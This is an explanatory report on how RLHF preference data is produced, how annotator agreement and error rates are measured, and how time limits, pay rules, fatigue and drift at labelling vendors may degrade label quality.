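# Annotator fatigue, vague guidelines and shortcut labelling in human feedback data collected under deadlines

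## How is human feedback data made, and what does annotator agreement show?

Human feedback data records people's judgments of a language model's answers. A developer shows a person two answers to the same request, the person marks the better one, and many thousands of these choices are used to train the model. Developers adopted this method because nobody can write a formula for a helpful or considerate answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. The people who make these choices are called annotators, raters, labellers or crowdworkers, and most are contractors. They may be tired, their instructions may be unclear, and some may skip part of the text to work faster. Any of this can put wrong labels into the data, where they look the same as correct ones.

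### One pair, from prompt to trained model

*Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) reprints an item from a dataset that Anthropic released in 2022. A user asks how to steal a car, is told that it is illegal, and replies that they don't care. One candidate answer repeats that theft is illegal and dangerous and suggests Uber or Lyft. The other says that it would be illegal whether or not the user cares, and that everyone would be better off if people followed the law. An annotator chooses between the two answers, and the prompt, the answers and the choice together make one preference pair.

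Anthropic collected such pairs through a chat window (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). At each turn of a conversation, the annotator saw two possible replies, picked one, and continued from there, so a typical conversation yielded about four comparisons. Annotators picked the more helpful and honest reply for the helpfulness data, while for the harmlessness data they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful reply. The first batch held 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons.

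Next the laboratory fits a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. What ties the numbers to the choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference, so adding ten points to both scores changes nothing. Under this formula, A has a 50% chance of being chosen when the scores are equal, 73% when its score is one point higher, 88% when it is two points higher, and 27% when it is one point lower. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. If the annotator in the car example clicks the wrong answer by accident, fitting moves the two scores in the wrong direction.

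A well-fitted reward model predicts which answer annotators choose, even if the other answer is better. Bai and colleagues tested such predictions and found that models trained only on helpfulness data gave very accurate probabilities, while models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident.

The last step trains the language model itself. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version OpenAI used for InstructGPT. The language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO shifts the language model towards answers that score higher. A penalty grows as the model's wording drifts from where it started, which limits how far PPO can push it towards higher scores. This stage used about 31,000 prompts and no human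 labels. Because the reward model stands in for the annotators, their habits, good and bad, affect far more answers than they read.

OpenAI also saved annotators effort by having them rank between four and nine answers to a prompt at once. It then split each ranking into all its possible pairs, which gave six pairs for four answers and 36 for nine. One careless ranking of nine answers can therefore spoil up to 36 labels.

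Annotators produce demonstrations and ratings as well as preference pairs. In a demonstration, the annotator writes the answer that the model should have given, and the model learns to imitate it. InstructGPT's first training stage used demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. In a rating, the annotator scores a single answer on its own, for example from 1 to 5. Nathan Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of his course on training from human feedback that almost everyone trains on pairwise comparisons and keeps ratings as supplementary data. One reason to prefer comparisons to demonstrations is that judging is much easier than writing. A person can often tell which of two poems is better without being able to write either.

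Recording only which answer an annotator chose discards information about how strongly they preferred it. Anthropic's interface let annotators rate the strength of their preference on a scale that Lambert describes as having eight points and no option for a tie. Bai and colleagues dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally, so among those that remained, a weaker preference counted as much as a strong one.

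### Who does the work

Usually, a laboratory pays a vendor, which recruits and pays annotators to label the data. The laboratory supplies the guidelines, the written instructions on what counts as a better answer. Lambert reports that the laboratory and vendor settle detailed instructions for every task after signing a contract, and that people outside the laboratory normally never see them. OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT were among the first public examples. The vendor delivers the data in batches. Lambert describes a typical contract of about $500,000, in which the two sides narrow down goals and methods during an early ramp-up period and discard much of the first batches.

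The two 2022 projects were smaller and more hands-on. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data vendor. It selected them with a screening test, trained them, wrote instructions for each task and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Anthropic recruited its own annotators on Upwork and on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. It left the meaning of "helpful" and "harmful" largely to the annotators' intuition, hoping that variety and numbers would substitute for close checking. It spot-checked the annotators' writing instead of measuring label quality, conjecturing that good writers are good judges. When Bai and colleagues singled out the most prolific of Anthropic's annotators for review, roughly 20 people accounted for about 80% of the data.

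The way workers were paid affected how quickly they produced data. Upwork made it easy to pay by the hour, and Bai and colleagues found it easier to encourage very high-quality conversations there. Mechanical Turk workers, who are paid by the task, produced data much faster and supplied about 80% of the total. Nobody compared the accuracy of the two groups' labels, so it is unknown whether the faster group's labels were less accurate.

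Collection has to keep pace with model training because labels lose some of their value once a newer model is ready. Preference data works best when its answers come from the model in training or a close relative, since different models write differently and a reward model is most reliable on the kind of text it has seen. Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book, calls this on-policy data and treats it as one of the field's two main difficulties, along with cost. Anthropic updated its models roughly every week for about five weeks and gave each new version to the annotators.

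### Where people still judge in 2026

Machines now do much of what annotators did in 2022. If a mathematics problem has a known answer, a program can check each solution and label a correct one as better than an incorrect one. Code can also check whether an answer follows certain instructions. If the prompt asks for an answer in lowercase, a developer can sample one answer with that constraint and one without it, and the pair needs no human label. Lambert describes preferences as what developers "reach for when there is no right answer", for example when judging which explanation is clearer or which tone is kinder.

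Models now make many of those softer judgments as well. The *RLHF Book* discusses the example of Anthropic's character training, which shapes a model's personality. People write down traits that the model should have. The model then generates requests relevant to a trait, writes several answers, and ranks them by how well they fit the description, using the written traits as a grading rubric. Amanda Askell of Anthropic has said the procedure works "without any human data", though the company also says that it depends on researchers who closely check how each trait changes the model's behaviour. People now set the criteria and inspect the results instead of judging individual answers.

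According to the *RLHF Book*, the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods behind it. Human comparisons are certainly still used in evaluation. Companies show users two answers side by side in their products, and Arena, a firm that grew out of a public site for blind comparisons of models, reached about $100 million in annualised revenue within some eight months of starting to sell such tests. Lambert describes the data industry as far more complex than it was, with vendors now also supplying environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks. Preference pairs are thus a smaller share of a larger business, and they are still used where nobody has found a checkable answer, which is also where bad labels are hardest to spot.

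### Agreement and kappa

Without an answer key, the obvious way to judge labels is to give the same item to two people and see whether they choose alike. Inter-annotator agreement is the share of items on which they do. (A laboratory can also show one person the same item twice, or mix in gold items, whose labels it settled beforehand.)

Raw agreement flatters annotators, since two people who toss coins over two options will agree half the time. Kappa corrects for this:

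kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. When annotators choose between two options and pick each about half the time, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is twice the observed agreement minus one. Chance agreement rises when annotators favour the same option. If two annotators each click the left-hand answer nine times in ten without reading, they will agree on 82% of pairs and their kappa will be zero.

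The most frequently quoted agreement figures come from two 2022 datasets. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT's training annotators, who had passed a screening test of their judgment, agreed with one another 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points). Rounded to 73%, that is a kappa of 0.46. A second group, whom OpenAI hired from the same vendors without the test, agreed more often, at 77.3%. This is a reason not to treat agreement as a measure of skill.

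The agreement figure usually cited for Anthropic's data, about 63% (a kappa of 0.26), is the average agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers on about 320 examples. It does not measure how often crowdworkers agreed with each other. Bai and colleagues, who made the comparison, also suspected that the sample was a poor one, because their reward models did several points worse on it than on the full test set. The gap between this 63% and OpenAI's 73% does not show that Anthropic's annotators were less careful, since the pairs, the instructions and the people compared all differ.

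Dsouza and Kovatchev later gave each of 720 items from the Anthropic dataset to two of 33 graduate students. The students could also answer "neither", which makes agreement harder to reach. The two students made the same choice on 59% of items, with a kappa of 0.40. When the same students rated each answer separately and the researchers derived a preference from the two ratings, agreement was 54% and kappa 0.38. This small difference is poor support for the common belief that comparisons yield more reliable data than ratings. A student's direct choice matched the preference implied by that student's own ratings only 60% of the time. The instructions were deliberately generic, so tighter guidelines might well have produced better results.

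Carefully recruited annotators also disagree. *HREF* (2024), a benchmark of how well models follow instructions, tested 50 native English speakers with degrees on easy pairs, kept 16, and paid them $16 an hour. Agreement between each annotator's choice and those of the other three still ranged from about 60% to 74%, depending on the type of task.

Figures like these are part of the case for AI judges. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers scored 900 answers from AI assistants. The typical worker's agreement with the average of the others was 0.32 on alpha, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa, while OpenAI's o3 model reached 0.58 against the human average. The researchers who inspected the disagreements tended to side with the model. They suspected that the workers had lacked knowledge or had spent too little time on each task, but did not test either explanation. The workers'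 scores were collected to check an AI judge, and nobody trained a model on them.

### From agreement to an error rate

Agreement is easy to measure, but what a developer wants to know is how many labels are wrong. Under strong assumptions one can convert the first into the second. Suppose that every pair has one right answer, that all annotators err at the same rate e, and that one person's mistake says nothing about whether another will make it. Two annotators then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

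agreement = (1 − e)^2 + e^2

Solving for the error rate gives e = (1 − √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2. InstructGPT's 73% agreement corresponds to an error rate of about 16%, or roughly one label in six. Anthropic's 63% corresponds to about 24.5%, or roughly one in four.

The second number, 24.5%, is less certain than the first, even if the model is right. It assumes that researchers and crowdworkers erred equally often, which there is no reason to expect, so it illustrates the formula more than it estimates anything in the dataset. If the researchers were always right, the crowdworkers were wrong on 37% of the pairs; if the researchers erred on 10%, the crowdworkers erred on about 34%.

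Both of the main assumptions can fail. The two answers in the car thief example show how the first can fail. Some people will prefer the reply that offers a taxi and others the reply that holds firm on the law, and neither group has misread anything. If annotators split evenly on such pairs, the formula gives an error rate of 50% even though nobody made a mistake. How much disagreement counts as error depends on what the guidelines asked for.

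Independence fails in less visible ways, first because some pairs are harder than others. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), a forerunner of InstructGPT, reports agreement rates from about 65%, for the least proficient annotators on the most difficult comparisons, up to about 85%. Averaging over such a range makes the estimated error rate too low. In an extreme case, half the pairs are so easy that everyone gets them right and half are so hard that everyone guesses. Overall agreement is then 75%, which the formula converts to an error rate of 15%. The true rate is 25%, with all the errors in the hard half.

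The same study allows a rough check on how independent the annotators' mistakes were. Annotators agreed with one another 72% of the time, and with the researchers at the same rate. On pairs that several people had labelled, the majority choice of three annotators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. Voting should have raised agreement to about 78% if errors were fully independent, and should have changed nothing if all the disagreement came from pairs on which everybody guesses. The result is close to the independent case, which suggests that much of the disagreement came from ordinary slips that other annotators can outvote. Discussion raised agreement even more. Researchers agreed on 65% to 80% of pairs, depending on difficulty, when they labelled separately, and on about 95% of the pairs they had discussed. Some of that rise may come from people noticing what they had missed, and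 some from people giving way to a colleague.

The vote cannot reveal a mistake that the annotators and the researchers share. Bai and colleagues did not expect their crowdworkers to do much fact-checking, and report that the workers often preferred answers with web links that did not work. When two annotators are misled by the same dead link, their agreement lowers the error rate the formula gives.

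## Do release deadlines reach the people who label the data?

Annotators rarely know when the model they are helping to train will be released, and some do not know whose model it is. *How AI’s Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) cites a count by the Dutch research centre SOMO, which found that five large technology companies buy data work through at least 30 intermediary firms. A release date can therefore affect annotators only through what their employer asks of them. The employer might time each task, tie pay or rankings to output, or set a delivery date that leaves too little time for pilots, training and review. Each of these pressures should damage the labels differently.

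A task timer mostly reduces how much annotators check. Most people can't read much faster on demand, so when time is short they stop looking things up and thinking over close choices. This should have little effect on short, easy pairs and cause most of its errors on long and technical ones, where annotators can prefer a fluent answer with a wrong drug dose to a correct one that reads less well.

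Annotators have a reason to hurry when their pay or ranking depends on how much they label, even if the time limit is long enough. Labels should then be less accurate on easy pairs too, and the drop should vary between annotators, because some will rush to earn more and others will keep reading.

A delivery date does harm when it leads the laboratory to skip the pilot before labelling starts or the review after it ends. A pilot is a small trial batch that shows the laboratory where its guidelines are ambiguous or annotators misread them. Without one, all the annotators may apply the same faulty instruction, and agreement figures cannot reveal a mistake that everyone shares. If the laboratory skips the review, it trains on batches that it would otherwise have thrown away.

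### A time budget for 100,000 pairs

Suppose a laboratory wants 100,000 preference pairs in three weeks, and its vendor has 200 annotators who each work 30 hours a week. These numbers are invented but plausible. Together the annotators have 18,000 hours, or an average of 10.8 minutes for each pair.

The time per pair falls to 3.6 minutes for each annotator if the laboratory asks for three labels on every pair, so that a majority can overrule one person's mistake. Reading speeds vary a lot, but at an assumed 240 words a minute, two 500-word answers take about 4.2 minutes to read. The annotator would run out of time about 140 words before the end of the second answer, without having read the prompt, checked a fact or compared the answers.

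If all of that takes four more minutes, a careful label takes about 8.2 minutes. Giving every pair three careful labels would take roughly 40,800 hours. The same staff would need nearly seven weeks, and finishing in the original three weeks would require about 450 annotators. At $15 an hour, wages alone would rise from $270,000 to about $612,000, more than the entire $500,000 contract that Lambert describes as typical.

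A pilot reduces the time for each pair further. If the vendor spends the first of the three weeks on trial batches and training, the remaining two weeks allow 7.2 minutes per pair, or 2.4 minutes per label if each pair gets three labels. Once the date, the staff and the number of pairs are fixed, a manager can add a pilot or a second opinion only by cutting the time annotators have to read.

Many real tasks involve more than choosing between two answers. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) uses leaked documents to describe the work of contractors who improve ChatGPT for OpenAI. They read a real user's prompt, sometimes with a whole conversation, summarise what they think the user wants, and then rate and critique several answers. Nobody could do that properly in 3.6 minutes if the answers were long.

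### Timers on Google's raters

Much of the public evidence on timers comes from people who rated answers for Google. The earliest account is also the closest to preference data. According to Search Engine Land's *Google search quality raters shift focus to chatbot response rating*, which summarises a report by Insider, some of Google's contract raters began in early 2023 to put chatbot answers ahead of their usual work on search results. They had between 60 seconds and several minutes to read a prompt and pick the better of two answers. Some told Insider that they could not research technical topics in that time and ended up guessing, and one described the problem as three hours of research for a 60-second task.

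*Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023), a Bloomberg report published that July, had better evidence because it drew on internal documents as well as interviews with six current contract workers. The documents showed complicated instructions for auditing answers from Bard, the predecessor of Google's Gemini, and time limits as short as three minutes. Workers, some of whom earned as little as $14 an hour, said their workload and the complexity of their tasks had grown over the previous year as Google competed with OpenAI. They judged answers on medication doses and state laws without expertise in either.

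In its guidelines, Google told raters to look for misleading content using their current knowledge or a quick web search, but said "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check". In one worked example, an AI answer about Michael Jackson dated the film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988, which Google classed as a minor error.

That instruction applied to ratings of helpfulness, and Google had decided how much a small factual error should count. A rater who let the wrong date pass had followed the guidelines, and the label would mislead only someone who took it as a judgment of accuracy. In its reply to Alba, Google similarly said that some workers who worried about accuracy may have been rating tone or presentation. But the same guidelines also required raters to make sure that answers contained no inaccurate or misleading information. In three minutes, a rater could catch only the errors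 they already knew about or could find almost at once.

Ed Stackhouse, who rated for Google through the vendor Appen, wrote to Congress in May 2023 that the pace could make Bard a "faulty" and "dangerous" product. He told Alba that an AI system flagged workers for taking their time. Google disputed this and said Appen was responsible for all performance reviews. Appen did not respond, and Accenture, another vendor, said it does not comment on client work. In its replies, Google did not dispute the three-minute limits.

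Two years later, raters at a different vendor made a similar complaint. casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) reproduces a September 2025 Guardian article by Varsha Bansal. She interviewed ten current and former raters at GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary that rates Gemini and other products for Google. One rater started in early 2024 with 30 minutes for each task. Six months later she had 15 minutes to read, fact-check and rate answers of about 500 words each, sometimes longer. She said the change made her doubt the quality of her work. Another rater, Rachael Sawyer, described doing dozens of tasks a day with ten minutes for each.

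Fifteen minutes is much longer than the 2023 limits, but cutting the timer from 30 minutes to 15 more than halves the time for checking. Suppose a task had two answers of 500 words each, as comparisons at GlobalLogic typically did. At 240 words a minute, reading both takes 4.2 minutes under either limit. That leaves 25.8 minutes for checking before the change and 10.8 after it, a cut of 58%. Any further cut would also come out of checking time, until none was left and the rater had to skim.

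GlobalLogic declined to comment. Google told the Guardian that its suppliers employ the raters and that their ratings help to measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If Google uses the ratings only for measurement, rushed work would distort the measurements but wouldn't change the model unless someone acted on them. However, the word "directly" makes the reply hard to interpret. Preference data affects a language model only through a reward model, so a company could truthfully say that this data has no direct impact on the model either. Outsiders cannot tell which of Google's ratings, if any, are used to train a reward model.

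### How common the complaint is

Interviews with six or ten people cannot show how many raters face such limits. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* provides somewhat broader evidence from a survey of 160 US data workers and interviews with 15 of them between April and July 2025. The report is by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), which belongs to the Communications Workers of America, and the advocacy group TechEquity. The respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and Welocalize.

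Of those surveyed, 69% had to meet an "average estimated time" for their tasks, and more than half of these felt the estimate was often too short to do the task accurately. If everyone answered the question, about 110 people had time estimates and at least 56 of them, roughly a third of the whole sample, often found the estimates too short. More than 60% at least occasionally skipped tasks or escalated them to someone else because the time was too short, and 33% did so every week.

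An annotator who skips a task avoids giving it a bad label, but someone else may still give it one. If a skipped task goes back into the queue, the people who finally label the longest and hardest items will tend to be those most willing to label them quickly. Time limits in the software can have the same effect. In *digital boss*, a blogger's account of his own AI training work, Salomons (2026) describes tools that timed out when he took too long and gave the task to somebody else. According to a TechCrunch report cited by the Guardian, Google told contractors working on Gemini in December 2024 to stop skipping prompts for lack of expertise, and instead to rate the parts they understood and add a note.

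The survey is good evidence that the complaint extends well beyond Google's raters, but its percentages are a poor guide to how many annotators in the industry share it. The union tested the questionnaire on its own members and then circulated it on social media and through worker networks, so people with a grievance had more reason to answer. The respondents included content moderators and search raters as well as people who compare model answers. Some of the numbers are also inconsistent. In the summary, 87% of respondents regularly receive tasks for which they lack adequate training, but the categories behind that figure total 83% and include people who said it happened "sometimes".

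### What an overrun costs the annotator

A time limit matters more when workers lose pay for exceeding it. A Telus worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the company pays only up to the estimated time, so a reviewer who spends ten minutes on a five-minute task is paid for five. A former worker at Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, said that a task with a one-hour maximum expires after an hour and pays nothing. Outlier also pays by the task, according to Arends.

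These rules create different incentives. For a task estimated to take five minutes at a nominal wage of $15 an hour, the table shows what the annotator actually earns per hour at three speeds.

| Payment rule | Takes 3 minutes | Takes 5 minutes | Takes 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly, with no cap | $15 | $15 | $15 |
| Hourly, up to the estimate | $15 | $15 | $7.50 |
| Hourly, but nothing if the task runs over | $15 | $15 | $0 |
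| Fixed price of $1.25 a task | $25 | $15 | $7.50 |

Only the fixed price rewards an annotator for beating the estimate, so it is the rule most likely to make annotators rush easy pairs too. A cap on paid time penalises only overruns, so it should cause the most harm on long items, much as a timer does. Under the rule that pays nothing for a task that overruns, an annotator loses all pay for the task at the time limit. Someone who is 55 minutes into a one-hour task and still unsure therefore has a strong reason to submit something.

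Rankings can give workers a reason to work fast even when they are paid by the hour. One GlobalLogic contractor, who called the estimated time "the almighty driver" in a period of layoffs, told the union's researchers that workers never knew whether they ranked in the middle or at the top. Salomons found that the company calculated his performance from the time he took. Josh Dzieza of The Verge interviewed dozens of workers who produce training data. He writes, in a passage that Longreads reprints, that earning decent money depends partly on working fast and meeting each platform's mysterious productivity metrics.

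Well-paid specialists describe the same pressures. In October 2026 the Turkish news site bianet published the account of "Victoria", a communications expert who worked through a talent broker on a project for a leading AI laboratory. Soon after she started, she says, the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and she got no pay for tasks that ran over. Meanwhile the project's workforce tripled. There were not enough tasks to go round, and people claimed each new one within seconds. Victoria went from 20 paid hours a week to three in her last two weeks. This scarcity gave workers another reason to rush, because finishing early left them free to claim the next task. This is a single pseudonymous account that names neither the broker nor the client, so no company has had to answer it.

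### Training and review cut short

There is less direct evidence about delivery dates, because annotators do not see the contracts. They do see how projects start, and several describe starts far more hurried than the ramp-up period in Lambert's typical contract. Rebecca Jackson-Artis told the Guardian that she had less than a week's training at GlobalLogic before she was editing and rating answers for a Google shopping search product. Her managers first told her to put quality before quantity and gave her no time limit. Within days they were asking why a task had taken her an hour, and two months later a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done".

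*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is to teach AI to replace them"), a 2026 article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, describes a worker called Katya who joined a project for the data company Mercor. Mercor paused the project two days later and then cancelled it. Its next offer came at 6:30 on a Sunday evening, with an online introduction to start 45 minutes after she signed. The job was to judge chatbot conversations on qualities such as tone and how well the chatbot followed instructions. Having just lost one project without warning, she accepted and worked until she had to sleep.

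Katya's evening shows how an abrupt start and insecure work can leave annotators tired and barely familiar with the guidelines. It doesn't explain why Mercor was in such a hurry. A model release could have caused the rush, but so could a client who signed late or a vendor who found too few people.

The union survey found similar problems with training. Only 15% of respondents called theirs highly effective, and 36% called it not effective. A fact-checker in Florida said the instructions seemed "thrown together" and were revised three or four times in quick succession, and guessed that such instructions caused 75% of all poor or unusable work. One would expect such rapid revisions when a team has skipped the pilot and finds the ambiguities during production.

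GlobalLogic reviewed ratings by having a second rater label the same item. If the two disagreed, they met to settle on a rating. One rater told the Guardian that the more domineering person bullied the other into changing their answer. Agreement figures taken after such meetings would make the judgments look more reliable than they were. A vendor with a delivery date would have little reason to investigate, since the client receives its ratings either way.

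### An expensive exception

Some AI labs have paid for slow work. The Information reports that OpenAI paid at least 300 people $100 an hour to answer PhD-level questions that took about two hours each on average. One question required comparing laboratory methods for testing variants in human regulatory DNA and making a recommendation within a $50,000 budget. The account comes from one person involved in the project.

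At those rates, each answer cost about $200 in pay. A Bard rater on $14 an hour who used the full three minutes cost 70 cents. The jobs are very different, because OpenAI's experts wrote answers for a model to learn from, while the Bard raters judged existing answers. Still, the comparison shows that the industry does not have to rush this work, since a laboratory can pay an expert to spend two hours on a single item if it thinks the data is valuable enough.

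A long task can still be rushed, though. The former Outlier worker also described two-hour slots for adversarial probing, in which workers try to make a model misbehave. Those who failed within the two hours earned nothing. OpenAI's experts took two hours on average, which could happen whether they worked at their own pace or under a strict limit.

### From a release date to a wrong label

Showing that a release date caused a wrong label would require evidence that the date shortened the data project, that the shorter project left annotators less time or training, and that they would have chosen a different label with more of either. None of the accounts above covers all three steps, and none reports both a release date and a measured label error rate.

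The middle step has the best support. Bloomberg had documents showing the three-minute limits, and workers at unrelated vendors describe similar timers and rules about unpaid overruns. Workers can also report reliably on their own behaviour, so when raters say they guessed, that is direct evidence of how they produced some of their labels.

Raters are less able to say whether the labels were wrong. A rater who guesses between two answers is still right about half the time, and those who spoke to Alba did not know where their feedback went. They also cannot say how typical they are. Unhappy workers have more reason to talk to a reporter or a union, which could make the public record too harsh, but fear of reprisals keeps others quiet, which could just as easily make it too mild. Fortune (2025) covered a labour complaint against GlobalLogic in which a task lead named Levario said the firm introduced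 a new policy on its "social spaces" after he circulated a union survey about pay and conditions.

The evidence that release dates lead to shorter labelling projects is mostly about timing. Google's raters started to receive AI tasks in January 2023, about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Google opened Bard to 180 countries and territories in May, and by June Appen was offering raters bonuses to work longer hours on AI products. This is decent circumstantial evidence that the race to release AI products brought raters more work at short notice. It is much weaker evidence that the race shortened the time allowed for each task, because cutting a task from 30 minutes to 15 halves its labour cost, and a company might want that saving whether or not a release is coming. One contractor on Google projects recalled a manager telling staff to get their times down or lose their jobs, "because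 we don't have this project yet". In that account, the pressure came from the risk of losing a contract to a competitor, and nobody mentioned a launch.

If release dates drive the timers, limits should tighten before a launch and relax afterwards, whereas cost-cutting would keep them tight all year. The Guardian article describes what happened after one launch. In May 2024, weeks after Google released its AI-written search summaries, one of them advised a user to put glue on pizza. A GlobalLogic rater recalled an immediate focus on quality, which by Bansal's account did not last long. This is consistent with a company that slows down when mistakes become public, but a single episode could have other explanations.

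Vendors could settle much of this from their own records, which should show, week by week, the time limit, how long each annotator took and how accurate they were on gold items. They could start with GlobalLogic's cut in the time limit from 30 minutes to 15. New annotators with no time limit could relabel a sample of pairs from before and after the cut, and the vendor could count how often they reversed the original label. If reversals rose after the cut, and rose most on the longest answers, the rater's doubts about her own work would have been justified.

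## Do tired or hurried annotators label worse?

Fatigue is a temporary loss of attention that builds up during work and fades with rest. Drift is a change over days or weeks in how an annotator applies the guidelines, and it can happen even when they are well rested. Time pressure has external causes, such as the timers and payment rules described above, and can make labels worse as easily at the start of the day as at the end.

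Fatigue, drift and time pressure should leave different patterns in the data. With fatigue, accuracy falls towards the end of a session and recovers after a break. With drift, an annotator labels the same pair differently in week six than in week one, even when rested. Under time pressure, errors rise as the time limit gets shorter.

These patterns are harder to interpret because people speed up as they learn a task. In the data behind *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018), labelling times fell over roughly the first 25 tweets, so annotators were slowest when they were fresh but inexperienced. Speed alone is therefore a poor sign of tiredness. The researchers discarded each annotator's labels after the fiftieth, partly because they saw possible signs of fatigue later on.

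### Three students and 3,565 tweets

Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, analysed a project to label tweets in Setswana, a language spoken mostly in South Africa and Botswana. Three students, native speakers of the language, marked each tweet as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. They trained on 65 tweets, discussed their disagreements, then labelled seven batches of 500. The software recorded the time of every label and hid the students' choices from each other.

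Agreement fell from a kappa of 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh and last. The researchers set chance agreement at 20%, or one divided by the number of possible labels, so these values mean that two students agreed on about 94% of tweets in the first batch and 68% in the last. More than half of the decline came between batches four and five, when kappa fell from 0.82 to 0.64. The kappa for the whole dataset was 0.76, which researchers conventionally call excellent, but this overall figure doesn't show the decline.

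The students also became more likely to give the same label several times in a row. The average run of identical labels was about 1.4 to 1.5 tweets long in training and 1.7 to 1.9 by the last two batches. The increase was clearest for two of the three students. Abdulmumin and colleagues read it as a sign of "autopilot", meaning the students had stopped thinking about each tweet.

However, a change in the tweets could produce the same increase. If tweets arrive in random order, the average run length is

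1 / (1 − the sum of the squared shares of each label)

The finished dataset is about 15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, so an attentive annotator would produce runs of the same label averaging about 1.6 tweets. For a batch with 10% positive, 30% negative and 60% neutral tweets, the average would be 1.85. Runs of five or more also became more common from batch five, when agreement was falling fastest, but a more lopsided mix of tweets would have the same effect.

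Meanwhile the median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds by batch six. This faster pace doesn't seem to explain the fall in agreement. The students sped up most between the first two batches, while agreement held steady, and agreement fell most after their speed had levelled off. They also spent nearly the same time on tweets they agreed on as on tweets they didn't.

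This is evidence against a simple link between speed and bad labels, though it doesn't rule one out. Hard tweets probably take longer and cause more disagreement, which could hide the damage from rushing the easy ones. Neither a tweet's length nor the software's confidence that it was in Setswana predicted agreement. But neither measures irony, which the researchers say often makes negative and neutral tweets hard to tell apart. The students confused those two labels more than three times as often as any other pair.

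### Does the time between labels matter?

What best predicted agreement was how much time passed between the first and last student's label for the same tweet.

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Kappa between students who labelled the same tweet drops by 0.18 once the gap between their labels passes one minute, then is the same for gaps of several minutes as for gaps of several hours. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that students who labelled a tweet within minutes of each other had similar energy levels and a similar view of borderline cases. This explanation fits the figures badly, because changes in energy or standards should affect agreement little in the first few minutes and more over a day.

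The tweets in the top row may have been labelled in an unusual setting. Three people labelled each of the 901 tweets within a minute of one another, so they were probably working through the same list at the same time, perhaps in the same room. The software hid their labels from one another, but they could still have talked, though there is no evidence that they did. Talking would have raised their agreement without necessarily making their labels more accurate.

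The time gaps also grew over the project, from an average of less than a day in the first two batches to more than 20 days in the seventh. Most of the short gaps must therefore come from early batches, when the students were newly trained. Anything else that got worse over the project would make long gaps look harmful. The study does not compare short and long gaps within the same batch, which would be the obvious check.

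The students' workload changed between batches. They labelled the first three in March, during ordinary lectures. Batch five ran from 10 to 18 April, when tests and assignment deadlines pile up at the end of the university's first quarter. Batch seven ran until 24 May, the day before the university pauses non-academic activities ahead of exams. The researchers argue that this pressure led the students to spread their work over more days, and that the longer gaps lowered agreement. But the pressure could also have lowered agreement directly, by tiring or distracting the students. If so, requiring everyone to finish a batch within 48 hours, as the researchers recommend, might help little or even add to the strain.

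With only three annotators, one person could have caused much of the decline, since each annotator belongs to two of the three pairs compared. Kappa also would not have detected any drift that all three shared. The decline is unlikely to be a fluke, because Abdulmumin and colleagues cite an earlier project in Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá in which agreement also fell from batch to batch. The Setswana data shows that a small team can become much less consistent within ten weeks, but it is weak evidence about the cause. It also concerns the sentiment of tweets, so the drop may be a different size for preference pairs.

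### Crowdworkers who stayed accurate

A much larger study, *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016), found almost no decline. It examined about nine million annotations from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, collected over three to nine months. Workers described parts of images, wrote questions and answers about images, or checked whether other people's questions and answers were correct. The table shows the average accuracy of workers who completed at least 100 sets of items, at the start and end of their time on a task.

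| Task | Accuracy at start | Accuracy at end |
|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking questions and answers | 88.1% | 89.0% |

The workers who checked answers also became about 25% faster, going from 4.5 seconds per item to under 3.4, without losing accuracy. In the Setswana project, too, people sped up without an obvious drop in quality.

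Hata and colleagues measured accuracy as agreement with a majority of other workers, which could be misleading if everyone became careless together. Their own judgments matched the majority's on 98.2% of 1,000 sampled items, and new workers who voted on 15,000 items six months later reached the same majority decision 99.3% of the time. If workers had generally become less careful, these checks would probably have revealed it.

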